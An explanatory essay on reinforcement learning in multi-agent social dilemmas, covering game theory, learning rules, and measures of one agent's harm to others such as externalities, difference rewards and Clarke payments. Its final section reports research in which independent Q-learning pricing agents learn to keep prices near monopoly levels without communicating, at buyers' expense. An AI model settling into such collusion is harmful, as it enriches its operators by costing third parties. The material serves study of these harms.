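# Learning algorithms in multi-agent social dilemmas: how each class behaves and how its harms can be measured

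## Social dilemmas and the kinds of agent that learn in them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant does better by acting selfishly, yet all of them do worse when everyone acts that way. Fishing crews on a shared stock and housemates with a dirty kitchen both face one. *Social Dilemmas* (Kollock, 1998) describes these situations as a tension between individual and collective rationality. Social scientists and biologists have long used small games to study them. Computer scientists now study the same games, and more complex ones, with learning programs as the players.

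A reinforcement learning agent is a program that picks actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents can make these adjustments in quite different ways, and the method they use affects everyone who shares their environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore studied what happens socially when every agent follows a given learning rule, rather than what an agent ought to do.

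### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 (the temptation payoff) and cooperating earns 3 (the reward). If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 (the punishment) and cooperating earns 0 (the sucker's payoff). Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Two players who both reason this way will defect and earn 2 in total, instead of the 6 they would have earned by cooperating.

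Leibo and colleagues give the general test for a two-player dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give each player a higher payoff than mutual defection, than cooperating with a defector (the sucker's payoff), and than taking turns at exploiting each other (here 3 a round against an average of 2.5). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Greed is present when temptation exceeds reward, and fear is present when punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026)
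describes a game with greed alone as Chicken and one with fear alone as a Stag Hunt.

Repetition changes the calculation, because a partner can now react. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely and a reward *t* rounds away counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the partner plays "grim trigger": it cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth

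3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A defection brings 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, since nothing better than mutual defection remains:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates values on either side of this threshold. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting 5.67; at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. An experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have learned nothing about the algorithm, because the more valuable choice changes with γ.

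A player must be more patient for cooperation to be worthwhile with a milder partner. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so it punishes a defection only once, and a player can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. Alternating earns 5/(1 − γ²), which is more than steady cooperation earns when γ is below 2/3.

Cooperation is also only one of many stable outcomes. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than 1, including one in which the first player averages about 4.3 a round and the second averages 1.01. These outcomes require memory, because an agent that cannot condition its actions on past play can sustain only mutual defection.

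### Dilemmas that unfold in a world

In real social dilemmas, people overfish or show restraint through thousands of small acts rather than a single choice to cooperate or defect, and they only partly know what others are doing. The usual model is a Markov game, which has a set of states. In each state, all the agents act at once. The state and their joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. In many versions, an agent sees only its surroundings. The Prisoner's Dilemma played once is the special case with one state and one step.

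A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies (rules for choosing actions from observations) rather than single actions. Leibo and colleagues define it using two sets of policies that don't overlap, one counted as cooperative and the other as defecting. A policy from each set plays against one from its own set and one from the other, which gives four long-run payoffs. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these payoffs satisfy the inequalities for a matrix dilemma.

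Sorting the policies takes judgement because cooperativeness comes in degrees. The experimenter chooses a behavioural measure, such as how often an agent attacks, and sets two cut-offs on it. Policies that fall between the cut-offs belong to neither set. Very different environments can also produce the same four payoffs, so a matrix extracted this way leaves out much of what drives behaviour.

With more than two players, a single payoff matrix is not enough. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test worlds, plots the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector against the number of co-players who cooperate. Co-players are all the other agents in the game, whether or not their interests conflict with one's own. In a social dilemma, an agent must earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than it would by cooperating while everyone else defects.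 Fear is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when few co-players cooperate, and greed is present if they earn more when many do.

Many-player dilemmas come in two main forms. In a public-goods dilemma, someone must contribute to provide something everyone can enjoy, and each person is tempted to leave it to others. In a commons dilemma, the resource already exists and everyone must hold back from using it up. Carpenter (1998) notes in *Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* that it is typically hard to exclude people from such a resource. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) use a standard environment for each form in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river stays clean, but cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples. In Harvest,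 apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers.

Different remedies work better in public-goods dilemmas and commons dilemmas. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) compared agents that lose reward for earning more than others with agents that lose reward for earning less. The penalty for earning more worked particularly well in public-goods dilemmas, while the penalty for earning less worked better in commons dilemmas, where it led agents to punish defectors promptly.

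### How an agent learns from reward

A reward is the number an agent receives after acting. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve randomness. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected total discounted reward for taking a particular action in a particular state and following the policy afterwards.

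Tit-for-tat is a convenient example because the other player faces only two states, one where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. With γ = 0.6, when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, the optimal Q-values are 7.81 for defecting and 7.69 for cooperating. When it is about to defect, they are 3.81 for defecting and 4.69 for cooperating. Choosing the action with the higher Q-value each time produces the alternating exploitation described above, without any reasoning about the partner's motives.

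Value-based methods estimate these numbers from experience. In Q-learning, the most familiar of them, the agent acts, observes its reward and the next state, and shifts its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [reward + γ · highest Q in the next state].

In Q-learning with all estimates at zero and a learning rate α of 0.1, a first successful defection worth 5 raises that action's entry in the table to 0.5. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that Q-learning provably converges to the optimal Q-function when states and actions are finite and step sizes are suitable. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network.

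Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, and the agent moves them in the direction that raises its expected return J:

∇J(θ) = E[Q(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action *a* more likely, and the Q-value sets how far to move in that direction. In practice, the agent can play out an episode, add up the rewards that followed each action, and reinforce each action in proportion to its total. These totals are noisy because they also depend on chance and the co-players' actions.

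Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning both a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of each state's value, called the critic. The actor learns from the difference between the payoff it receives and the critic's estimate. For example, an agent that cooperates half the time in a single round against a partner that always cooperates has an expected payoff of 4. Defection yields 5 and cooperation yields 3, so both actions look good by raw payoff. Measured against the critic's estimate of 4, defection scores +1 and cooperation −1, which separates the two actions much more clearly. Wei and colleagues trained their agents this way.

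### Where play can settle

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The only equilibrium in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Other games have several equilibria with very different payoffs, so reaching an equilibrium is not evidence that the agents did well.

A correlated equilibrium adds a shared signal, something like a traffic light. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no agent has an incentive to deviate from its instruction. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in Chicken. Two drivers who both swerve get 6 each. If one goes straight while the other swerves, the first gets 7 and the second gets 2. If both go straight, they get 0. Half the time, the mediator tells both to swerve. The rest of the time, it tells one to go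 straight and the other to swerve, choosing each driver equally often. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so it does best by obeying. A driver told to swerve expects 14/3 whether it obeys or not, so it has no reason to disobey. The drivers' combined payoff averages 10.5, against 9.33 in the best Nash equilibrium.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. It requires only that no agent can expect to gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the signal, while the others follow it. For example, suppose a signal makes two players of rock-paper-scissors always show the same sign, each sign a third of the time. Every round is a draw, and a player who committed to one sign would do no better on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "rock" knows that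 the other has rock too and would win with paper.

Coarse correlated equilibrium, the weakest of these concepts, matters most for learning agents. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done, in hindsight, with the best single fixed action. If every agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, their overall pattern of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Low regret does not prevent a bad collective result. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because an agent that sometimes cooperates would have done better by always defecting.

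### Four questions that separate the classes

Learning algorithms for social dilemmas differ in what the agent updates, what it assumes about its co-players, whose reward it maximises and how far ahead it looks.

Some agents update estimates of how much each action is worth, others update their policy directly, and actor-critic agents do both. An agent may also keep a weight for each action in a fixed set, or beliefs about how its environment and the other agents behave. What an agent updates limits what it can do. For example, an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value cannot deliberately randomise, so it keeps cycling between actions in a game whose only equilibrium is random play, such as matching pennies.

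An independent learner makes the simplest assumption about its co-players, treating them as part of the environment while it improves its own reward. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, in which the agent does not reason about how the others learn. No-regret methods allow for co-players that might do anything. More elaborate agents model what a co-player will do, or how its behaviour will change in response to their own.

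An agent's learning algorithm does not determine whose reward it maximises. Guo and colleagues trained the same policy-gradient learner on individual rewards, on a common reward, and on mixtures in which each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and splits the rest among the others. With two players and *s* = 1/2, exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the temptation to exploit disappears. The drawback of full sharing, as Du and colleagues explain, is that agents cannot tell from a single group reward whose action earned it.

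An agent's foresight depends partly on its discount factor, whose consequences were already worked out for grim trigger. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 per time step, which gives an effective horizon of about a hundred steps in episodes of a thousand. Foresight also depends on whether the agent accounts for how its behavior changes what its co-players learn when they update their policies between episodes. No discount factor within an episode captures this.

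### Why learning beside other learners breaks the guarantees

If every co-player's policy is fixed, an agent faces an ordinary one-player problem, and Q-learning's convergence proof applies. Garrido-Merchán states this as an exact result and stresses that the condition rarely holds. When the co-players are also learning, the consequences of the same action in the same state change over time. The agent's stored experience then reflects policies its co-players no longer use, and its estimates average over their successive policies.

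A Stag Hunt shows how learning can lead two agents to a worse outcome. Two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 1, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3 regardless. Stag is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than two-thirds of the time. Early in training, when the partner is still acting at random, stag averages 2.5 and hare 3, so both agents correctly learn to prefer hare. By the time the random phase ends, each agent's preference for hare gives the other good reason to keep hunting hare.

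A partner's changing policy matters less in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection earns more whatever the partner does. When agents have memory and play repeatedly, the better action depends on the partner's current policy. For example, an agent does better to cooperate with a partner playing grim trigger, but to defect against one that always defects. The guarantees fail in exactly the versions of the dilemma where cooperation is possible.

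Remedies for this instability are only partial. Some training schemes give the critic access to every agent's action, which removes some of the confusion, but the other agents' policies keep changing. Garrido-Merchán also reports a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no smooth, memoryless, deterministic rule that ignores the other players' payoffs can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, which rules out a broad family of simple remedies. The theorem does not cover rules with some memory and randomness. The instability may sometimes help. Du and colleagues cite work arguing that larger populations can push agents to explore where they would otherwise have got stuck.

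Leibo and colleagues call the changing environment "a feature, not a bug" for describing real interactions, where other people also learn. But to decide whether their worlds were dilemmas, they matched policies that had already finished training and recorded the payoffs. Those payoffs exclude the losses that the agents inflicted on each other during training.

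## Measuring the harm one agent causes the others

When agents that learn together end up badly off, an observer may want to know how much worse the group did than it could have, and how much of that loss each agent caused. The agents' rewards mostly show how the group did. Working out how much of the loss one agent caused requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had that agent acted differently or been absent. Researchers have built several measures of each, and they give quite different numbers on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

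### How badly the group does

The price of anarchy is the best total reward a group could achieve divided by the total at its worst Nash equilibrium. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation yields a total of 6 and the only equilibrium, mutual defection, yields a total of 2, so the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou formalised the ratio in 1999 and applied it to scheduling jobs on parallel machines.

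The price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large. *Cities at Play* (2026) gives an example in which residents choose where to live. The best arrangement is worth 1 + δ in total, but at the equilibrium everyone lives in the same neighbourhood and the total is 2δ. The price of anarchy is therefore (1 + δ)/(2δ), which is 50.5 when δ = 0.01 and grows without limit as δ approaches 0.

The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It is also 3 in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. In the repeated game with γ of at least 1/2, two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation, so the price of stability falls to 1. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy stays at 3. Both numbers describe the game and don't measure how a particular pair of learners played it. To measure that, an observer can divide the best possible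 total by the total the learners actually earned. Two agents that each cooperate at random half the time earn a combined average of 4.5 per round, which gives a ratio of 1.33. For no-regret learners, theorists can sometimes bound this ratio in advance.

Ratios of this kind also depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes nobody's incentives, but the price of anarchy drops from 3 to 26/22, or about 1.18. Subtracting 1 from every payoff makes the denominator zero. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, avoid this problem by measuring the smallest multiple of the group's total that each player would have to receive, on top of its own payoff, for the best outcome to become an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total by 1, so the selfishness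 level is 2/1 = 2. Adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change this value.

The selfishness level can also differ between games that have the same price of anarchy. Suppose members of a group can pay into a pot, which is then doubled and shared equally among all members. The price of anarchy is 2 whether the group has four members or a hundred, but the selfishness level rises from 0.5 to 0.98 because each contributor in the larger group gets back a smaller share of what they pay in.

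In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argue that no single number can describe how a group is doing in a world that unfolds over many steps, so they use four measures. Rᵢ denotes agent i's total reward over an episode of T steps with N agents.

- Efficiency is the sum of all the Rᵢ divided by T. (The paper's text calls it an average over players, but its formula divides by the number of steps.)
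- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. To calculate it, add up the gaps between Rᵢ and Rⱼ over all ordered pairs of agents, divide by 2N times the group's total reward, and subtract the result from 1.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. A high value means that the resource lasted.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step. In their world, an agent can hit another with a beam that removes it for 25 steps.

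Here are the four measures for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Both always cooperate | Both always defect | One always exploits the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sustainability | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 for the exploiter, undefined for the other |
| Peace | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only efficiency separates mutual cooperation from mutual defection. Equality is perfect in both, sustainability depends on when rewards arrive but not on their size, and peace cannot vary because neither player can remove the other. Sustainability and peace become informative when agents can deplete a resource and fire a weapon at each other. Late in training, Perolat and colleagues' agents fired at each other more and more, so peace fell. Efficiency and sustainability still rose, because agents in time-out were not eating apples, which gave the apples time to regrow.

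Equality can mislead when read alone. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had language models write programs to control ten agents in the river-cleaning game Cleanup. One method sometimes produced a program under which every agent cleaned and none ate, which scored a perfect 1.00 for equality but −2.87 for efficiency. Efficiency alone can be just as misleading. Programs developed for efficiency scored 3.20 for efficiency and 0.55 for equality, while programs developed to raise the reward of the worst-off agent scored 3.16 and 0.98. Because a single program controlled all ten agents, these results are limited evidence about self-interested learners, but they show that two groups with nearly the same total reward can divide it very differently.

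### What one agent's action costs the others

An externality is an effect of an agent's action on others that the agent's own reward does not reflect. Here, "social harm" means a harmful externality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that defects instead of cooperating against a cooperator gains 2 (5 instead of 3), and the other player loses 3 (0 instead of 3). Against a defector, it gains 1 (1 instead of 0), and the other player loses 4 (1 instead of 5). Defecting does more damage to a defector because the defector would have earned 5 if the player had cooperated, while a cooperator would have earned only 3.

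A tax equal to the harm would remove the incentive to defect. Defecting on a cooperator would yield 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting on a defector would yield 1 − 4 = −3, less than the 0 from cooperating.

*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines an externality in similar words but calculates it as the group's total under the best joint action minus the total when one agent alone departs from it. For a defector this gives 6 − 5 = 1, because its own gain of 2 offsets most of the other player's loss of 3. Hua and colleagues report that a tax based on this formula makes cooperation the dominant choice in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, a tax of 1 would leave a player who defects on a cooperator with 4, which is still more than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

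The difference reward is another measure based on the group's total. It equals

group total − group total if this agent had taken a default action instead,

with everyone else's actions unchanged. If the default is to cooperate, defecting on a cooperator scores 5 − 6 = −1 and defecting on a defector scores 2 − 5 = −3. Each score is the agent's gain minus the other player's loss: 2 − 3 and 1 − 4.

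Researchers devised difference rewards for teams that share one reward, to show each agent its own contribution. An agent's difference reward is the group's reward minus a term that does not depend on what the agent actually did, so any action that raises the difference reward also raises the group's total. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that calculating it requires either the full reward function or a simulator that can return to the same state and try another action. The work grows with the number of agents. In a one-step test, *Look Back* (2026) counts one evaluation for what happened and one more for each agent's counterfactual, or 61 for a group of 60. COMA, a related method that considers many alternative actions for each agent, needed 1,201.

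A difference in immediate reward also leaves out harm that arrives later. In Perolat and colleagues' world, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of growing an apple at each step if three or four apples are nearby, but only a 1 per cent chance if one or two are. An agent that eats one of three apples adds 1 to the group's total at once but makes new apples less likely to grow there. Difference rewards at later steps omit this loss because both sides of each comparison start from the depleted patch. COMA can include it because it compares Q-values instead of immediate rewards, though Castellini and colleagues point out that a Q-function for the joint actions of many agents is hard to learn accurately.

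The individual figures also need not add up to the group's loss. When both players defect, each has a difference reward of −3, for a total of −6, but the group has lost only 4 compared with mutual cooperation. If the defections are counted one after the other, the first accounts for 1 of the 4 and the second for 3, so each player's share depends on whose defection is counted first.

### Charging for harm: the Clarke payment

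Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, compare the side effects of a powerful AI system to the pollution caused by companies that maximise profit, and call the measurement of such impact "a major open question". Their question covers the impact of any policy, whether or not other learning agents are present. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that existing work had studied the side effects of single agents, and lists settings with several agents among its open questions. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the open problem as one about harm between agents and offer what they call a partial answer. It uses mechanisms, which are rules that turn agents' reports into a joint decision and payments.

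In the mechanism they start from, each agent reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each agent then makes a Clarke payment, equal to

the highest total the others could have had under any outcome − the total the others get under the selected outcome.

Ng and colleagues give the example of two agents at the mouth of a tunnel that only one can enter. The treasure at the far end is worth 100 to one agent and 90 to the other. The mechanism sends in the agent that values the treasure at 100 and charges that agent 90, the value the other agent loses by staying out. The agent left outside pays nothing.

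The payment also gives agents a reason to report honestly. An agent's value for the outcome, minus its payment, equals the group's total value for that outcome minus a term that the agent's report cannot change. The agent therefore does best when the mechanism maximises the true total, and it cannot gain by reporting falsely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mechanism selects mutual cooperation, which has the highest total payoff. Each player's partner gets 3 but could have had 5 by defecting while the player cooperated, so the mechanism charges each player 5 − 3 = 2. It does this even though cooperating harms nobody by the externality measure. After paying, each player keeps 1, the same as under mutual defection.

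The payment measures how much welfare the others lose when an agent's interests are taken into account. Ng and colleagues describe it as the difference in the others' welfare with and without the agent's participation, but the formula's "without" case ignores only the agent's interests. The agent's actions can still be chosen for the others' benefit, so this case includes an outcome in which the agent cooperates and its partner exploits it. A cooperator pays 2 because its partner had to give up that outcome. The payment can therefore be positive even when the agent has done nothing wrong.

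The next table compares the measures. Gains and losses are relative to cooperating, and cooperation is the default for the difference reward. The last column applies the Clarke formula to every outcome, including those the mechanism would never select.

| What the agent does | Agent's gain | Other's loss | Difference reward | Clarke formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
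| Defects on a cooperator | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects on a defector | 1 | 4 | −3 | 4 |

Defecting raises the Clarke figure by 3 against a cooperator, from 2 to 5, and by 4 against a defector. These increases equal the externalities, so both measures give the same difference in harm between defecting and cooperating. The externality measure sets zero harm at cooperation, while the Clarke formula sets it at the best outcome the others could have had. Unlike either measure, the difference reward also counts the agent's own gain.

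Measuring harm against the others' best outcome can mean charging an owner for keeping their own good. Suppose a seller values its good at 60 and a buyer values it at 40. The mechanism rightly leaves the good with the seller, but charges the seller 40 because the buyer could have had something worth 40. Ng and colleagues discuss this case and suggest setting both payments to zero when there is no trade. The mechanism must then subsidise the trades that do happen. If the buyer valued the good at 100, for example, the mechanism would collect 60 from the buyer and pay the seller 100.

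### Choices hidden in the numbers

Any measure of the harm one agent does depends on the default, which is the action the agent is assumed to have taken otherwise. If the default in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, defecting scores 0, cooperating with a cooperator scores +1 and cooperating with a defector scores +3. Cooperation still leads by 1 and by 3, as before, so the default matters little for training. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a measure of this type stays aligned with the group's total whatever default the designer picks. But when the measure is used to record harm, the default determines whether a defector has done damage or only failed to help. For example, an agent in Cleanup that eats apples and never cleans has deprived others of the apples it ate if the default is standing still, and is also responsible for the dirty river if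 the default is cleaning.

An agent's harm can be measured by comparing the others' payoffs with and without it, but some games don't define payoffs for when an agent is absent. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* sets an agent's actions to zero and likens the result to a world in which the agent "had never existed". This makes sense in an orchard, where removing an agent means that one fewer takes fruit. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no payoffs for a player without a partner, so an analyst would have to invent them.

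Castellini and colleagues avoid choosing a default action by averaging over the actions the agent would take under its current policy. This works well for training, but it judges each agent against its own usual behaviour. Against a cooperator, an agent that cooperates half the time scores −0.5 when it defects, while an agent that always defects scores 0. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past experience, which would similarly favour a habitual defector.

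The result also depends on who is counted. When two sellers cooperate to keep prices high, they gain at their customers' expense, but a total that includes only the sellers leaves out the customers' loss. Totals also differ in how they treat payments. Ng and colleagues subtract payments from social welfare, so mutual cooperation with Clarke payments is worth 6 − 4 = 2, no better than mutual defection. They note that other researchers count the mechanism as an agent that receives the money, which keeps the total at 6.

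The same change in one agent's behavior can help some agents and hurt others. Perolat and colleagues compared agents that fire the time-out beam with agents that don't. Early in training, switching one agent from firing to not firing lowered the returns of all the others. Later, when more than five agents were already not firing, the same switch helped those that still fired and hurt those that didn't, so whether it counted as a benefit or a harm depended on whose rewards were summed.

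*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) describes difference rewards as holding the other agents' actions constant. In a repeated game, though, the others would often have acted differently if one agent had changed its action. Suppose two players have been cooperating with discount factor γ = 0.6, one of them plays grim trigger, and the other defects. If every other move stays as it was, the defector gains 2, its partner loses 3, and the group loses 1. But the grim-trigger player would stop cooperating. If the defector then keeps defecting too, it ends up 1 worse off over the whole game and its partner 6 worse off (1.5 instead of 7.5), so the group loses 7.

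The gap can widen when co-players have time to learn new policies. With actions held fixed, an agent hit by the beam loses 25 steps of apple-picking. But Perolat and colleagues also trained a group that could not fire, and those agents often stripped the orchard before the episode ended. By this second comparison, the beam looks protective rather than harmful. Making the second comparison for each agent separately would require at least one extra training run per agent, and several more wherever results vary from run to run.

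Finally, all these calculations require knowing what each outcome is worth to each agent. In a simulation, the researcher sets the rewards and so knows them, but their scale is still a choice. If the researcher multiplies one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten, the total is highest when that player exploits the other (50 + 0, against 30 + 3 for mutual cooperation). Outside a simulation, an agent's valuations may be private, and an observer who cannot rerun events cannot calculate a difference reward directly.

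The Clarke payment relies on agents to report their private valuations, but they can form those reports in incompatible ways. In the tunnel example, suppose the agent that values the treasure at 100 anticipates the charge of 90 and reports only its expected profit of 10, while the other agent ignores its rival and reports 90. The mechanism then sends in the wrong agent and charges it only 10, although the treasure is worth 100 to the other agent. Ng and colleagues solve this by having every agent account for the others in the same way, which at first requires full knowledge of the environment. They then relax that assumption by letting agents learn their valuations, but warn that this may make honest reporting harder to ensure.

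## Q-learning sellers in a price duopoly

Researchers have tested Q-learning in social dilemmas since the 1990s. Each agent learns independently and keeps its own table of estimated values. The best-studied case is a simulated market in which two sellers repeatedly set prices. The sellers usually settle on prices well above the competitive level, at their customers' expense. Economists broadly agree on that result but dispute what keeps the prices high.

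### Early experiments in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play the repeated game against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more difficulty playing each other, because each learner's partner kept changing its behavior and neither started with any knowledge of the game.

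Sandholm and Crites also varied how many past rounds a learner could see, how long it kept exploring, and whether it stored its estimates in a lookup table or in a neural network that can carry information from much earlier rounds. Learners that saw more past rounds, used lookup tables and explored longer did best.

Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, proved that even Q-learners with no memory of past play, which cannot punish a defection, can settle on cooperation. Their theorem covers agents that replace each old estimate entirely with the latest payoff (a learning rate of 1), explore very rarely, and try an action less often the worse it looks. Such agents end up cooperating if

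reward − punishment > 2 × (punishment − sucker's payoff),

and defecting if the inequality runs the other way. The condition compares how hard it is to leave each outcome. A single agent's experiment can break up mutual cooperation, and such experiments become rarer as the reward rises above the punishment. To leave mutual defection, both agents must try cooperating in the same round, when cooperation looks worse to each of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides of the inequality equal 2, so the smallest rise in the reward would tip the agents into cooperation.

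Waltman and Kaymak cite earlier experiments in which memoryless learners always defected, so the outcome depends on the settings. Still, their theorem shows that Q-learners can reach a cooperative outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium and is not sustained by any threat. Q-learning sellers might reach high prices in the same way, which makes the evidence on prices harder to interpret.

### Two sellers and their buyers

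Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the market that most later studies use. In each period, two sellers choose from 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, without seeing each other's choice. Each unit costs 1 to make. Seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁. The formula for seller 2 is the same with the prices swapped. The 2 stands for the quality of the product, and the 1 at the end represents buyers' option to buy from neither seller. The parameter μ, set to 1/4, measures how different the two products are. With a smaller μ, buyers switch more readily to the cheaper one.

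If the sellers met only once, both would charge about 1.473, the competitive price, in the Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price of 1.925 would maximise their joint profit. If they can choose only between these two prices, the sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives their profits, with the row seller's first.

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.925** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
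| **Charge 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

In this game, cooperation between the sellers harms third parties, the buyers, because it keeps prices high. Buyers' surplus is the value buyers place on their purchases minus what they pay. For this type of demand, it equals μ times the natural logarithm of the expression in square brackets. When both sellers move from the competitive to the monopoly price, buyers' surplus falls by 0.388, from 0.715 to 0.327, while the sellers together gain only 0.229. Social welfare therefore rises from 0.446 to 0.675 if it includes only the sellers, but falls from 1.161 to 1.002 if it also includes the buyers.

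Undercutting has the opposite effects. A seller that drops its price from 1.925 to 1.473 while its rival stays put lowers the rival's profit by 0.219 and benefits buyers by 0.263. An observer who counts only the effects on the learning agents would record the price cut as a social harm.

### What the sellers learn

Each seller remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 table entries. With the learning rate of 0.15 and discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used in their main experiment, the Q-learning update is

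new Q(s, p) = 0.85 · old Q(s, p) + 0.15 · [profit + 0.95 · highest Q in the next state].

Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.78. Each earns 0.322 a period, which is worth 6.44 if it continues forever. One seller's table also shows 6.44 for cutting its price to 1.66. The seller tries this and earns 0.350. If the rival tends to respond with a cut of its own, the highest entry in the next state may be only 6.20. The new entry is then

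0.85 × 6.44 + 0.15 × (0.350 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.41.

Undercutting now looks slightly worse than staying at 1.78, even though it brought in more profit that period. Learning is slow because each period changes only one of the 3,375 entries.

The sellers start by choosing prices at random and explore less over time. Calvano and colleagues ended a run once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, runs took 850,000 periods on average.

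To measure the outcome, they calculated a profit gain that equals 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. Its average was between 70 and 90 per cent across the learning and exploration rates they tried, although the sellers could not communicate and had no instruction to collude. The collusion index applies the same scale to prices:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

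The collusion index and the profit gain can differ considerably. If both sellers charge 1.775, the collusion index is 0.67 but the profit gain is 0.87, because profits change little as prices approach the monopoly level.

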